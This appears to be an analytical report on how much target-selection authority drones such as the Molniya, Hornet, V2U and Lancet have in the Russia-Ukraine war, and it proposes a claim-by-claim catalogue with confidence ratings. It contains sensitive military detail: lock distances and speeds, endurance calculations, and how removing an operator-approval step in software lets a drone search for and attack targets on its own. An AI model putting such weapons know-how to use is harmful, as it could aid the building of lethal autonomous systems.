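| Measurement | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised time | Whole flight; number of minutes blank | Missing antennas and radio silence, according to Ukrainian officials |
| Search area | Blank | Officials named the petrol station but gave no boundary |
| Search duration | Above zero if the code is as described; length blank | Officials' account of the code |
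| Target classes | Propane tanks; rest of the list blank | Officials' account of the code |

The last two rows are design limits. Observed use is blank for both because nobody has shown that the drone had selected a tank before hitting the wall.

With these values missing, "fully autonomous", the phrase in most headlines, could describe very different weapons. If the search began at the edge of a petrol station 100 metres across and the drone flew at 30 metres per second, the software would have had about three seconds to choose a propane tank at a place the crew had already picked, much like the drone that dives on one of three parked tanks. If the search began at the edge of the city, the software would have had several minutes in which it could attack propane tanks in back gardens.

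ČT24 lists more target classes, including petrol stations as well as fuel tanks. It may have had access to more of the original, or a translator may have turned the destination into a target class. An analyst should record "propane tanks" as the common element and note the disagreement.

The outlets that carried the story all rely on the same newspaper article, so they do not independently confirm it. Some also report its claims with less caution. ČT24 quotes Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, as saying that the attack "would be" the first documented case of civilian deaths from such a Russian drone, while The Insider and Tom's Hardware state that it is the first. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) includes the qualification "experts believe" in the text but not in the headline.

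### The Hornet

Nearly all the information about the Molniya came from one side, whereas many people have described the Hornet and they seem to disagree. The Hornet's maker is Perennial Autonomy, Eric Schmidt's company, which also makes the Bumblebee. Ukrainian units have flown the Hornet since the spring of 2025.

Nick Brown, the Janes analyst whom Teslova quotes, said that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI find the targets. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, describes a more closely supervised drone. Dnes.bg reports him saying that a Starlink satellite terminal connects the Hornet to its operator, and that a target lock lets the drone finish its attack if the signal drops.

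The Hornet appears to have a search duration of many minutes in Brown's account and zero in Zhluktenko's. Brown was talking about what Ukraine "can" do, and Zhluktenko about how the drone ordinarily communicates and attacks. The Azov officer, who uses Hornets, confirmed both accounts. He said that the drone can recognise a type of target and engage it without an operator ("technically men can be out of this loop"), but that his unit's policy is to leave the decision exclusively to the operator. He also said that a person "usually" takes the final decision, which leaves some room for exceptions.

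The design limit comes from his description of what the drone can do, and the mission setting comes from his description of the policy, so neither value replaces the other.

| Measurement | Design limit | Mission setting, First Corps Azov, June 2026 | Observed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised time | Possibly most of the flight, if the crew allows attacks without a link | Remaining seconds of the dive, if the link breaks after the lock | Some dives lose the link; no published timing |
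| Search area | Above zero; size unknown | None for the software | Unknown |
| Search duration | Above zero; at most the endurance minus the flight out | Zero | No documented case above zero |
| Target classes | Military vehicles, including armoured ones; full list unknown | None for the software to attack by itself | Trucks and other vehicles hit, but who chose them is unclear |

Arithmetic can narrow two cells. Russian examiners found that the Hornet's cameras acquire targets at 300 to 500 metres on average. The drone cruises at 100 to 120 kilometres per hour, and Euromaidan Press reports a dive speed of 200 to 300. At speeds between 100 and 300 kilometres per hour, it covers the acquisition distance in about 4 to 18 seconds. That is the longest it would fly unsupervised in an ordinary lock on a stationary truck, if the link held until the lock.

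Euromaidan Press also gives an endurance of up to two hours. A 100-mile flight takes 80 to 97 minutes at cruising speed, which would leave 23 to 40 minutes to search. This estimate is rough because the same article gives the drone's maximum distance as 150 kilometres, slightly less than 100 miles, and the drones that fly further probably have different batteries.

Zhluktenko says that steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes tilt the Starlink antenna so far that it loses the satellite. The Hornet can therefore lose contact with its operator in the last seconds, even without jamming. Forces News reports that the Hornet transmits only once it is far behind the Russian front, which creates another gap in contact. If it stayed silent for 20 kilometres, the operator would have no picture for 10 to 12 minutes. Those minutes belong in the note on the longest gap.

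Rozouvan's defence source came closest to documenting machine choice, saying that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting. This is not enough to enter thousands of autonomous attacks under observed use, because "targeting" may mean only that the software suggested targets. According to the Russian findings that Shumlianskyi collected, the operator sees on-screen prompts about the type of each object and decides which to attack, so the search duration is zero even though the attack uses AI targeting.

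Shumlianskyi also reports that some Hornets have changed target and attacked infantry. Again, an operator could have made the change. These reports are a reason to write "people: unknown" in the profile instead of "no people".

### Updates that leave no mark on the airframe

The name "Hornet" covers drones of varying design. The Azov officer puts the range of the basic version at 50 kilometres and that of his unit's modified drones at up to 250. Rozouvan's source gives more than 200, while *РФ навчилася протидіяти дронам Hornet, що влаштували "логістичний локдаун"*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, gives 150 to 190. Each figure may be right for some Hornet at some date. Units make the modifications themselves, and the officer advises every unit to have its own drone laboratory.

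A longer range usually requires hardware that can be photographed, such as a bigger battery or a Starlink terminal on the fuselage, but a change in machine authority may not alter the drone's appearance. For example, a drone's software might detect a truck, draw a box around it, wait for the operator to press a button and then dive. If a programmer removes the wait, the drone searches by itself, and its search duration rises from zero to as long as the battery lasts, with no change to its wings, camera, processor or weight.

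Software can change all four measurements. An update may stop the operator from cancelling an attack after the drone locks onto a target, which lengthens unsupervised flight time. A new boundary file changes the search area, a new timer changes the search duration, and a retrained model adds or removes target classes. Physical changes mostly shift the upper bounds of these measurements, so the parts of a drone that outsiders can photograph are the least useful for judging its authority.

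This matters more because updates can be frequent. The Azov officer says that everything can change in three months, from navigation to control systems. Russian specialists who examined the wreckage similarly described the Hornet as a platform on which the maker keeps testing new solutions in combat. An account from May could therefore be wrong about a drone launched in September. Crews can also have reasons to change the settings on the same drone. UNIAN quotes a Ukrainian lieutenant who mentions problems with Starlink, and a crew that expects to lose its link has more reason to let the software attack alone. There is no evidence that any unit did so for that reason.

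Investigators who can read the memory can detect such changes by calculating a hash of the model file. A hash is a short string of characters that a program derives from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file even slightly. If the model files from two wrecks have the same hash, both drones carried the same model. Different hashes show that something changed but not how much. A crew can also alter the permitted classes in a separate settings file, which leaves the model file's hash the same. Outsiders can use hashes only if they are published, and the accounts of the case mention none published by Ukraine for the Molniya modules.

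An add-on such as TFL-1 can also give dozens of different-looking FPV drones the same terminal guidance. Counting airframes would then overstate the variety, because these drones all share one set of limits.

### Three catalogues of loitering munitions

Three existing lists of these weapons are obvious starting points. The Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College published one in 2017, mainly to show which countries and companies were making loitering munitions. In 2021 Mark Voskuijl, an aerospace engineer, assembled a database of their performance to compare designs. In 2023 Bode and Watts, scholars of international relations, published a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions to examine how automation was affecting the operator's role.

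The Bard list is useful today as a baseline because it shows which features were already on sale in 2017 and so were not inventions of the war in Ukraine. It is little help with search duration, since endurance is a poor substitute.

Voskuijl's database has the same limitation, but engineers can use it to test sellers' claims. If a seller advertises an endurance far above that of other drones of similar weight and propulsion, the claim should be checked before anyone derives a search duration from it. Performance figures don't cover target classes or whether a person can call off an attack.

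Bode and Watts come closest to assessing machine authority, because they looked at which parts of targeting the software can perform and which remain for the operator. Their sample is small, and a qualitative description such as "autonomous mode available" cannot show whether a later version searches ten minutes longer.

None of the three appears to have a later public edition. They are too old to cover the Hornet, the Bumblebee, TFL-1 and the Molniya with a Jetson Orin, all of which reached the battlefield or the public after 2023. The Vertical Flight Society's database of one-way attack drones is no newer than Bode and Watts's catalogue.

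Besides adding the missing drones, the catalogue needs one row per claim instead of one per loitering munition. With one row per munition, it has no natural place for a guidance module that fits on other companies' aircraft, or for a version that differs only in its software. It also mixes layers if a row combines a range from a brochure with a target from a combat video.

### A rule for recording claims

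In such a catalogue, each row would hold one claim about one measurement of one drone version. The next table shows some of the evidence from the two cases in this format.

| Version | Measurement | Value or range | Layer | Source type | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya with Jetson Orin | Unsupervised time | Whole flight, length unknown | Observed use | Officials on wreckage and radio signals | 6 July 2026 | Medium |
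| Molniya with Jetson Orin | Target classes | Propane tanks, list incomplete | Design limit | Officials on code in wreckage | August 2026 | Low |
| Hornet, Azov's modified version | Search duration | Above 0, length unknown | Design limit | Interview with user | June 2026 | Medium |
| Hornet, Azov's modified version | Search duration | 0 | Mission setting | Interview with user | June 2026 | Medium |
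| Hornet, lock mode | Unsupervised time | At most 4–18 s | Design limit | Calculation from wreckage and press figures | May 2026 | Low |

Zero, blank and "above zero" have to remain separate entries. Zero means there is evidence that the software could not choose a target or was not allowed to, while blank means the value is not publicly known. If a coder enters zero for every unknown, better reporting alone will make later drones seem to have gained authority.

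The date should be that of the flight or the examination, with the publication date in a note. Sorting Kokhanovskyy's test by publication date, for example, would place it in 2026, two or three years too late. If the source gives no date for the drone it describes, as with many interviews, the publication date can be used as the latest possible date.

For source type, the coder should trace each claim to its origin. Five news sites that summarise one newspaper article count as one source. An official and a journalist who interviewed only that official also count as one source.

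Confidence levels need definitions so that coders apply them consistently. A claim could rate high if someone without a stake in it has examined the drone, its files or uncut footage. It could rate medium if the speaker had direct access and either there is some outside check or the speaker has no obvious reason to mislead on that point. An interested party's unsupported claim would rate low, as would a calculation that depends on several assumptions.

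Even with these definitions, two careful people may disagree about the Molniya's target classes. The right choice is low, because a processor is no evidence of a class list. One of them might still choose medium because Nvidia confirmed the module, and a person coding alone may never notice the mistake. A second person should therefore code the same sources without seeing the first person's entries.

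The percentage on which they agree can be flattering. Suppose that two coders decide for 50 drones whether the search duration is above zero. Each answers yes for 10 drones, but they pick the same drone only 5 times. They agree on those 5 and on 35 noes, which makes 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. With so many noes, however, they would often agree by chance. If each answered yes at random for one drone in five, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68 percent of the drones. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, measures how far they did better than that:

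kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The score is low because the coders agreed on only five of the 15 drones that at least one of them thought could search by themselves. These 15 drones matter most for any claim about growing machine authority. The coders should discuss each of the ten they disagreed on and publish both answers where the sources do not settle the question.

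## What the record shows across drone generations, 2023–2026

Drone software may have chosen its own targets as early as 2023 or 2024. Since then, many more drones have gained the ability to finish a dive on their own after a person picks the target, but nobody has shown that any later drone searched for longer or over more ground than the early ones. The record therefore doesn't show that machine authority widened steadily with each generation during the war. In most attacks a person still chooses the target, though some Russian fixed-wing drones may be an exception.

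The table lists nine systems roughly in order of first documented use. The letter after each value shows its layer (D for design limit, M for mission setting, O for observed use), and the next word shows the confidence in that value.

| System | First documented use | Unsupervised time | Search area | Search duration | Target classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 with image recognition | Second half of 2023 | Blank | None (M, medium) | 0 (M, medium) | Recognises military equipment, list blank (D, low) |
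| Lock-on modules such as Underdog and TFL-1 | March 2024, in a demonstration | At most 20–100 s (D, low) | None (D, medium) | 0 (D, medium) | None to attack by itself (D, medium) |
| Kokhanovskyy's ten quadcopters | 2023 or 2024 | At least 10 min (O, low) | Above zero, size blank (M, low) | Above 0, length blank (M, low) | People and a truck hit, list blank (O, low) |
| Molniya with a target lock | May 2024 | Blank | None (D, medium) | 0 (D, medium) | None (D, medium) |
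| Bumblebee | Winter 2024–25 | Above zero in one dive, length blank (O, medium) | None (D, medium) | 0 (D, medium) | None to attack by itself (D, medium) |
| Hornet | Spring 2025 | At most 4–18 s after a lock (D, low) | Above zero (D, medium); none (M, medium) | Above 0 (D, medium); 0 (M, medium) | Military vehicles, list incomplete (D, medium); none to attack by itself (M, medium) |
| V2U | May 2025 | Whole flight in later versions, length blank (D, medium) | Above zero, size blank (D, low) | Above 0, length blank (D, low) | Vehicles, infrastructure and people, list incomplete (D, low) |
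| MS001 | 2026 or earlier | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Molniya with Jetson Orin | July 2026 | Whole flight, length blank (O, medium) | Blank | Above 0, length blank (D, low) | Propane tanks, list incomplete (D, low) |

The only numerical values in the table for search area and search duration are zeros. The Hornet's mission settings come from a single unit, and other units may allow more.

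### V2U and MS001

Among Russian drones, the V2U has the most evidence of machine target selection. Ukraine's military intelligence disclosed its existence and listed its parts. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, they include an Nvidia Jetson Orin, an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor, a Swiss microcontroller, and Chinese components, including motors and batteries. The drone navigates by comparing its camera image with stored photographs of the terrain. The agency also said the Jetson enables the drone to select targets, but a parts list cannot prove this.

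The clearest physical change between two generations in the record is the removal of the modem from the V2U. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained LTE modems, which connect a device to the mobile phone network. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or any other means of external communication, so the later V2U flies unsupervised from launch to impact.

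CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. It carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive over 40 to 60 kilometres, or more than 100 with a petrol engine. Its software reportedly includes YOLOv5, a widely used image detector, and picks out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. CSIS says it does this by contrast, shape and motion instead of by classifying objects, which is puzzling because YOLOv5 normally assigns a class to every object it detects. The crew can restrict the V2U to a list of target classes only if its software uses those classes to choose what to attack.

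In the May 2025 attack, which CSIS describes in more detail than any other, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, formed a circle above it, and then attacked together. If the software made that decision, the drones effectively chose a new search area in flight, which the United Nations expert group's December 2025 draft was meant to prevent unless a human intervened. But people on the ground can see drones circle without knowing why. The attack also came before the wrecks with modems, so an operator may still have had a link to the group.

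The drones fly in groups of six or seven at staggered heights and regroup after air defences hit one of them. They seem to keep formation by sight, recognising the distinctive markings on one another's wings, though CSIS presents this as an inference. On 18 May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist observed six drones with wings of different colours, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The institute does not name the model, but the 3-kilogram warhead, Jetson computer and petrol version all match the V2U. It also says the drone reportedly needs no operator to authorise the final strike.

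The MS001, a Shahed-type drone, also carries a Jetson Orin. Ukrainian air defences intercepted one in the Sumy region. International Business Times calls it autonomous and says its processor performs 67 trillion operations per second. The processor's speed limits how many camera frames a detector could examine each second, but it doesn't determine what the drone may attack. The MS001's row in the table is therefore blank, and the rows for other Shaheds known only by their processor should be too.

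### Has unsupervised time grown?

The Shahed, one of the war's simplest drones, probably makes the longest unsupervised flights. It takes three hours and 20 minutes to fly 600 kilometres to a fixed point at 180 kilometres per hour. A battery-powered V2U would reach the limit of its range in 36 minutes at an assumed 100 kilometres per hour. The maximum unsupervised flight time has therefore not risen. The V2U differs in that it may choose what to hit during a flight that nobody can stop.

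In everyday attacks, drones fly unsupervised for seconds. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of Ukraine's 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment says his unit's drones steer themselves over the last metres, according to 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. The best-documented increase between versions of one product is for Underdog, whose unsupervised flight time rose from at most 20 seconds to at most 100.

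Whether typical unsupervised flight time has gone up or down depends partly on whether it is measured by the mean or the median. Suppose that 100 small drones fly by radio and each loses its link two seconds before impact. Later, 60 of them use fibre and keep their link until impact, 30 still use plain radio, and 10 have a lock that carries them through the last 25 seconds without a link. The mean rises from 2 to 3.1 seconds because a few drones fly unsupervised for much longer, while the median falls from 2 seconds to zero because most are now supervised until impact. These numbers are invented, but since 2024 armies have adopted both fibre, which reduces unsupervised flight time, and locks, which increase it.

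### Have searches become longer or larger?

For search area and search duration, the only visible change is from zero to above zero. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, Ukrainian drones made that change in 2023 or 2024. On the Russian side, the V2U apparently made it in 2025, and the Molniya that exploded in Zaporizhzhia had made it by July 2026 if Ukrainian investigators read its code correctly. The Hornet's search area and duration could also be above zero, depending on what its crew chose.

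None of this shows that later drones search for longer. The V2U can fly 40 kilometres or more, while Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres to their search area, so the V2U could probably cover more ground. But a crew might have a V2U search only one crossroads, while Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters might have been assigned a whole district. The Harpy could already search for hours before the war, and the published evidence doesn't show that either of the later drones can search for longer.

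Search duration is mostly zero in daily use. Polozhukhno says his unit does not use drones that select and attack targets without an operator. On the Russian side, CSIS reports that a reconnaissance drone finds the Lancet's target, and a ground station selects it and sends coordinates and images to the munition. The ordinary Molniya also needs an operator to mark a target. CSIS counts about 2,200 launches of the twin-engined Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancet launches.

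A report relayed by the Institute for the Study of War does not fit this picture. It put Russia's launches of the drones with coloured wings at 30 to 50 a day in the spring of 2025, in test groups of two to six, or 900 to 1,500 a month. If the rate had held until September, and if these drones really chose their own targets, 26 to 37 percent of the launches of these three types would have involved drones that did so.

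This share may be too high, because the estimate is second-hand, the launches come from different months, and the institute judged in the same assessment that neither side had deployed such drones at scale. The total also leaves out small FPV drones. Ukraine alone built an average of over 160,000 drones a month in 2024, so even 1,500 launches would be a small fraction of all drone use. Still, a reliable monthly count of V2Us would show better than another press demonstration whether machine choice has become normal for Russia's fixed-wing attack drones.

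### Have target classes broadened?

The broadest set of permitted targets on record may also be the oldest. Kokhanovskyy said his drones would attack whatever they found in the area, and he reported that they hit a truck and killed soldiers. The V2U's reported target classes of vehicles, infrastructure and people might be equally broad. The other incomplete lists, which include targets such as propane tanks and military vehicles, show no trend over time.

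The number of objects that software can recognise has probably grown. ZALA Aero, the Lancet's maker, appears to have retrained its networks on larger and better image sets covering Western as well as Ukrainian equipment. CSIS also reports that the upgraded munition can aim for weak points on a vehicle. But a Lancet operator described switching on a feature he called "Ira" for the final approach, after people had selected the target. When the software is used this way, better recognition makes the strike more accurate but does not give the machine more authority to choose targets.

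A pilot may still be flying even the final approach in some of the attacks that the company presents as evidence of progress. Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of a Lancet attacking a Magura sea drone told CSIS that the Lancet's path looked as if a person was steering it. The Molniya, which was launched over five times as often as the Lancet in September 2025, has no target classes in its ordinary version and follows any moving patch that contrasts with the background.

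### Fibre, immature software and satellite links

Armies also overcame jamming with fibre-optic drones, which kept a person in control. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that Russia and Ukraine had both struggled with machine vision during 2024 and early 2025, and had expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead. Russian developers worked on both technologies at once so that the army would not have to wait for the machine-vision software. From mid-2024 their fibre-optic drones hit armoured equipment despite jamming, and they were simple enough to build in large numbers. By spring 2025 Ukraine was trying to catch up with Russian production, and a Ukrainian company commander said that his side was focusing on fibre-optic drones.

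The head of one Ukrainian drone company had blamed weak guidance algorithms in the summer of 2024. Jammers along the front line added to the problem, because crews could lose contact soon after launch, before the drone was close enough to lock onto a target. Another manufacturer, who called the technology "raw" in May 2025, said terminal guidance usually worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances but worked poorly on quadcopters, especially against moving targets.

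That complaint is now partly out of date. In September 2026 seven companies brought drones with guidance modules to a Ukrainian government test. Each multicopter had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Six of the seven passed and received a recommendation for purchase, according to Holovne v Ukraini's *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (2026). The army could now require ordinary suppliers to provide guidance onto a moving vehicle, at least on a test range without real jamming or decoys.

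Finding a target is harder for software than following one. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, software regularly missed targets that pilots could see, even though developers had trained it on footage of Russian tanks in fields. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, callsign Jack, said that nobody had cleanly solved the problems of reliability and identification. His colleague Walrus thought that both sides could already build fully autonomous drones but did not use them widely, and he expected adoption to increase within 18 months. They disagree less than it seems, because Jack was talking about what works reliably at scale and Walrus about what is possible at all.

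Satellite links have also let people control drones at distances where the drones would once have had to fly alone. The Hornet communicates through Starlink, and Russia's Molniya-2R reportedly does too. The 2R sends video to an operator beyond the horizon, while the Molniya version with a Jetson apparently had no link at all. The family has therefore developed in two directions, and considering only the Jetson version would overstate its move toward autonomy.

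The version without a link might be cheaper. A basic Molniya cost about $300 at first, compared with about $5,000 for one with better optics and a satellite connection. A Jetson processor costs a few hundred dollars. For a drone that destroys itself on its first attack, an army might prefer the cheap processor even if it makes more mistakes than an operator would. Russia is also paying for the connected approach, with a planned network of 292 low-orbit satellites that CSIS expects to keep drones connected where full autonomy is not achieved.

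Ukraine has similarly invested in remote control. In April 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced interceptor drones that crews can direct from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away, according to Reuters (2026). This distance doesn't affect machine authority as long as the connection holds, because a pilot who can cancel the attack from another country supervises the drone as much as one in a nearby trench.

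### How widely armies use AI guidance

The evidence is much clearer for growth in the number of drones with some onboard intelligence than for growth in the authority of individual drones. In August 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said that its forces were using more than 70 types of system with AI or computer vision to hit targets. According to Censor.NET's report of the statement, over 200 companies make drones with AI, and the state's online marketplace for military units offers 46 AI products, including modules for recognition, image stabilisation and terminal guidance. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have machine vision.

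These figures count products and companies, so one of the 70 systems that flew ten thousand attacks in a month would count the same as one that flew ten. They also mix very different functions, including some, such as image stabilisation, that involve no decision about a target. The ministry describes a drone that locks onto its target as it approaches and carries on if it loses contact, while a person makes the final decision on the target. On that description, nearly all of the growth belongs in the table's second row, where search duration is zero.

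In September the ministry added that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. Tenfold growth could mean a rise from 50 to 500 or from 5,000 to 50,000. Part of the increase may reflect better hit rates, because the ministry counted successful strikes, not launches. Even so, the increase would be very rapid for a force that began buying drones with onboard AI in 2024.

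The attacks also reach further. In May 2026 UNIAN, relaying Forbes, described Ukrainian drones striking vehicles on supply routes 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front. Journalists at a command post in the Kharkiv region had watched a crew launch one that locked onto its target in the final phase. Search area and search duration remain zero despite the longer range, because the lock is the same.

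In an October 2026 report by RBC-Ukraine, Ukraine's Council of Gunsmiths, an industry body, said that in most combat systems the algorithm handles calculation and detection, while a commander or operator decides whether to fire. A Radio Svoboda report from the same month on how the army uses AI has a more dramatic headline, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), which means "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator". Its summary quotes someone delighted that the software detects a target from a kilometre away, when the person may not see it at all, and uses a square for guidance.

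A square on a screen usually means that an operator is watching, so the quotation is better evidence that drones recognise targets from farther away than that they choose targets themselves. Recognition at a kilometre in daily use would be real progress on the FPV cameras that failed at 500 metres in 2025. But at that distance an operator might approve a square around something he can't make out, and so rely almost entirely on the software, even though the search duration would still be zero.

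The number of drones one person handles is also changing. Dmytro Sofyna, who heads the Ukrainian developer Winstars.AI, told RBC-Ukraine that people are gradually moving from flying one aircraft to giving a task to a group, where algorithms can divide up roles and routes. Focus's *Тотальная война дронов* (2026), citing Business Insider, quotes Nikita Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics as saying that soldiers are asking for this. His company's new reconnaissance drone flies to an area and returns almost at the press of a button, which saves the pilot work but doesn't involve the drone choosing a target.

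### Fedorov's statements

An official account of a Ukrainian test would be stronger evidence than Kokhanovskyy's, because he is a supplier. Fedorov, defence minister until July 2026, has spoken several times about autonomous drones, but mostly about interceptors, which target other aircraft.

In June 2026 he announced that an interceptor that automates 95 percent of the process from launch to destroying a Shahed had succeeded in combat trials in the Kharkiv region. Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region* quotes him as saying that the operator watches the targets, selects one and gives the order to attack. The software then flies the interceptor to the Shahed, recognises it and homes in. The remaining 5 percent therefore includes target selection, the step that matters most for machine authority. A drone could be 95 percent automated with a search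 duration of zero, while a drone whose software picks the target could be less automated overall.

By October Fedorov was working on new defence technology outside the government. LB.ua reports that he announced a jet-powered interceptor had shot down two Russian Geran-5 jet drones on their way to Kyiv, a month after its development began. Lasar's Group, a National Guard unit, carried out the trials. He described full autonomy, in which the drone detects and intercepts others without an operator, as the goal of further work, so his announcement is not evidence that Ukraine already had such a drone. He had also announced his own defence technology company, so he may gain from the demand he predicts.

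The minister came closest to announcing an autonomous strike drone in May 2025. According to the Institute for the Study of War, he said a new "mothership" could carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and autonomously find, identify and strike aircraft, air-defence systems or infrastructure. Three days earlier, a Ukrainian start-up had said that its GOGOL-M mothership, apparently the same aircraft, had carried out its first autonomous missions in a trial against Russian targets. The institute considered the degree of autonomy unclear. An authority profile could record the minister's claim as a low-confidence design limit, but the claim doesn't show that a drone chose and hit a particular object.

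### Capabilities that become public late

The known history of these drones changes as older information becomes public. New Scientist published Kokhanovskyy's claim on 10 June 2026, two or three years after the test. Ukraine released the LITAVR interceptor's specifications about eight months after units began receiving it. Attacks are harder to keep secret than an army's own tests because the enemy can photograph the fallen drones. The New York Times reported the Zaporizhzhia attack of 6 July 2026 seven weeks later.

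Such delays can create a false trend. Suppose armies tried no new forms of machine choice before 2023, then four each year from 2023 to 2026. One of each year's four becomes public that year, and one more becomes public in each of the next three years.

| Year | Actually tried | Became public that year | Known by the end of 2026, by year of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2024 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
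| 2025 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2026 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Counting news reports shows a fourfold increase, while sorting the same information by date of use shows a decline, even though the true number never changed. Sorting by date of use is still the better method because its counts become more accurate as more information comes out, but the counts for the most recent dates will always be too low. The lack of evidence for longer searches in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that nobody carried them out.

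### Each side's account of the other's drones

Ukraine and Russia both have reasons to describe the enemy's drones as uncontrolled and their own as under human control, because a drone that kills civilians without a human decision makes its owner look reckless. Officials also stress human control because their own rules and foreign partners may require it, while manufacturers advertise autonomy to buyers.

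The Russian site VPK.name writes that a Ukrainian drone goes into a "fully autonomous mode" when jamming cuts its link, but it also explains that an operator has already pressed the button to lock the target. The phrase is not unusual in headlines about this war, but it makes the most common kind of terminal guidance sound like the V2U.

Headlines about the Zaporizhzhia attack also varied in caution. The Norwegian technology site Tu.no ends its headline, *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), with "mener Ukraina" ("Ukraine believes"). Katola (2026) presents the drone's choice of target as fact in her headline, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*.

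Some reports also exaggerate what a country's own drones can do. The headline of Holovne v Ukraini's article on the September test says that drones with AI find and destroy targets by themselves, although the companies were testing terminal guidance. ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026) says in its headline that AI has begun to control drones on the battlefield, but in the article the defence ministry insists that a person makes the final decision.

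These interests also affect the comparative table. Ukrainian specialists supplied most of the evidence that the V2U and the Jetson-equipped Molniya choose their own targets, and most of the evidence that Ukrainian crews do not let the Hornet do so. Russia may have gone further, as the search-duration column appears to show, and the missing modems are physical evidence for part of that. But the Hornet and the V2U have the same search-duration entry in the design layer, above zero. They differ in the mission setting, which a Ukrainian officer supplied for the Hornet and which only a Russian crew could supply for the V2U.
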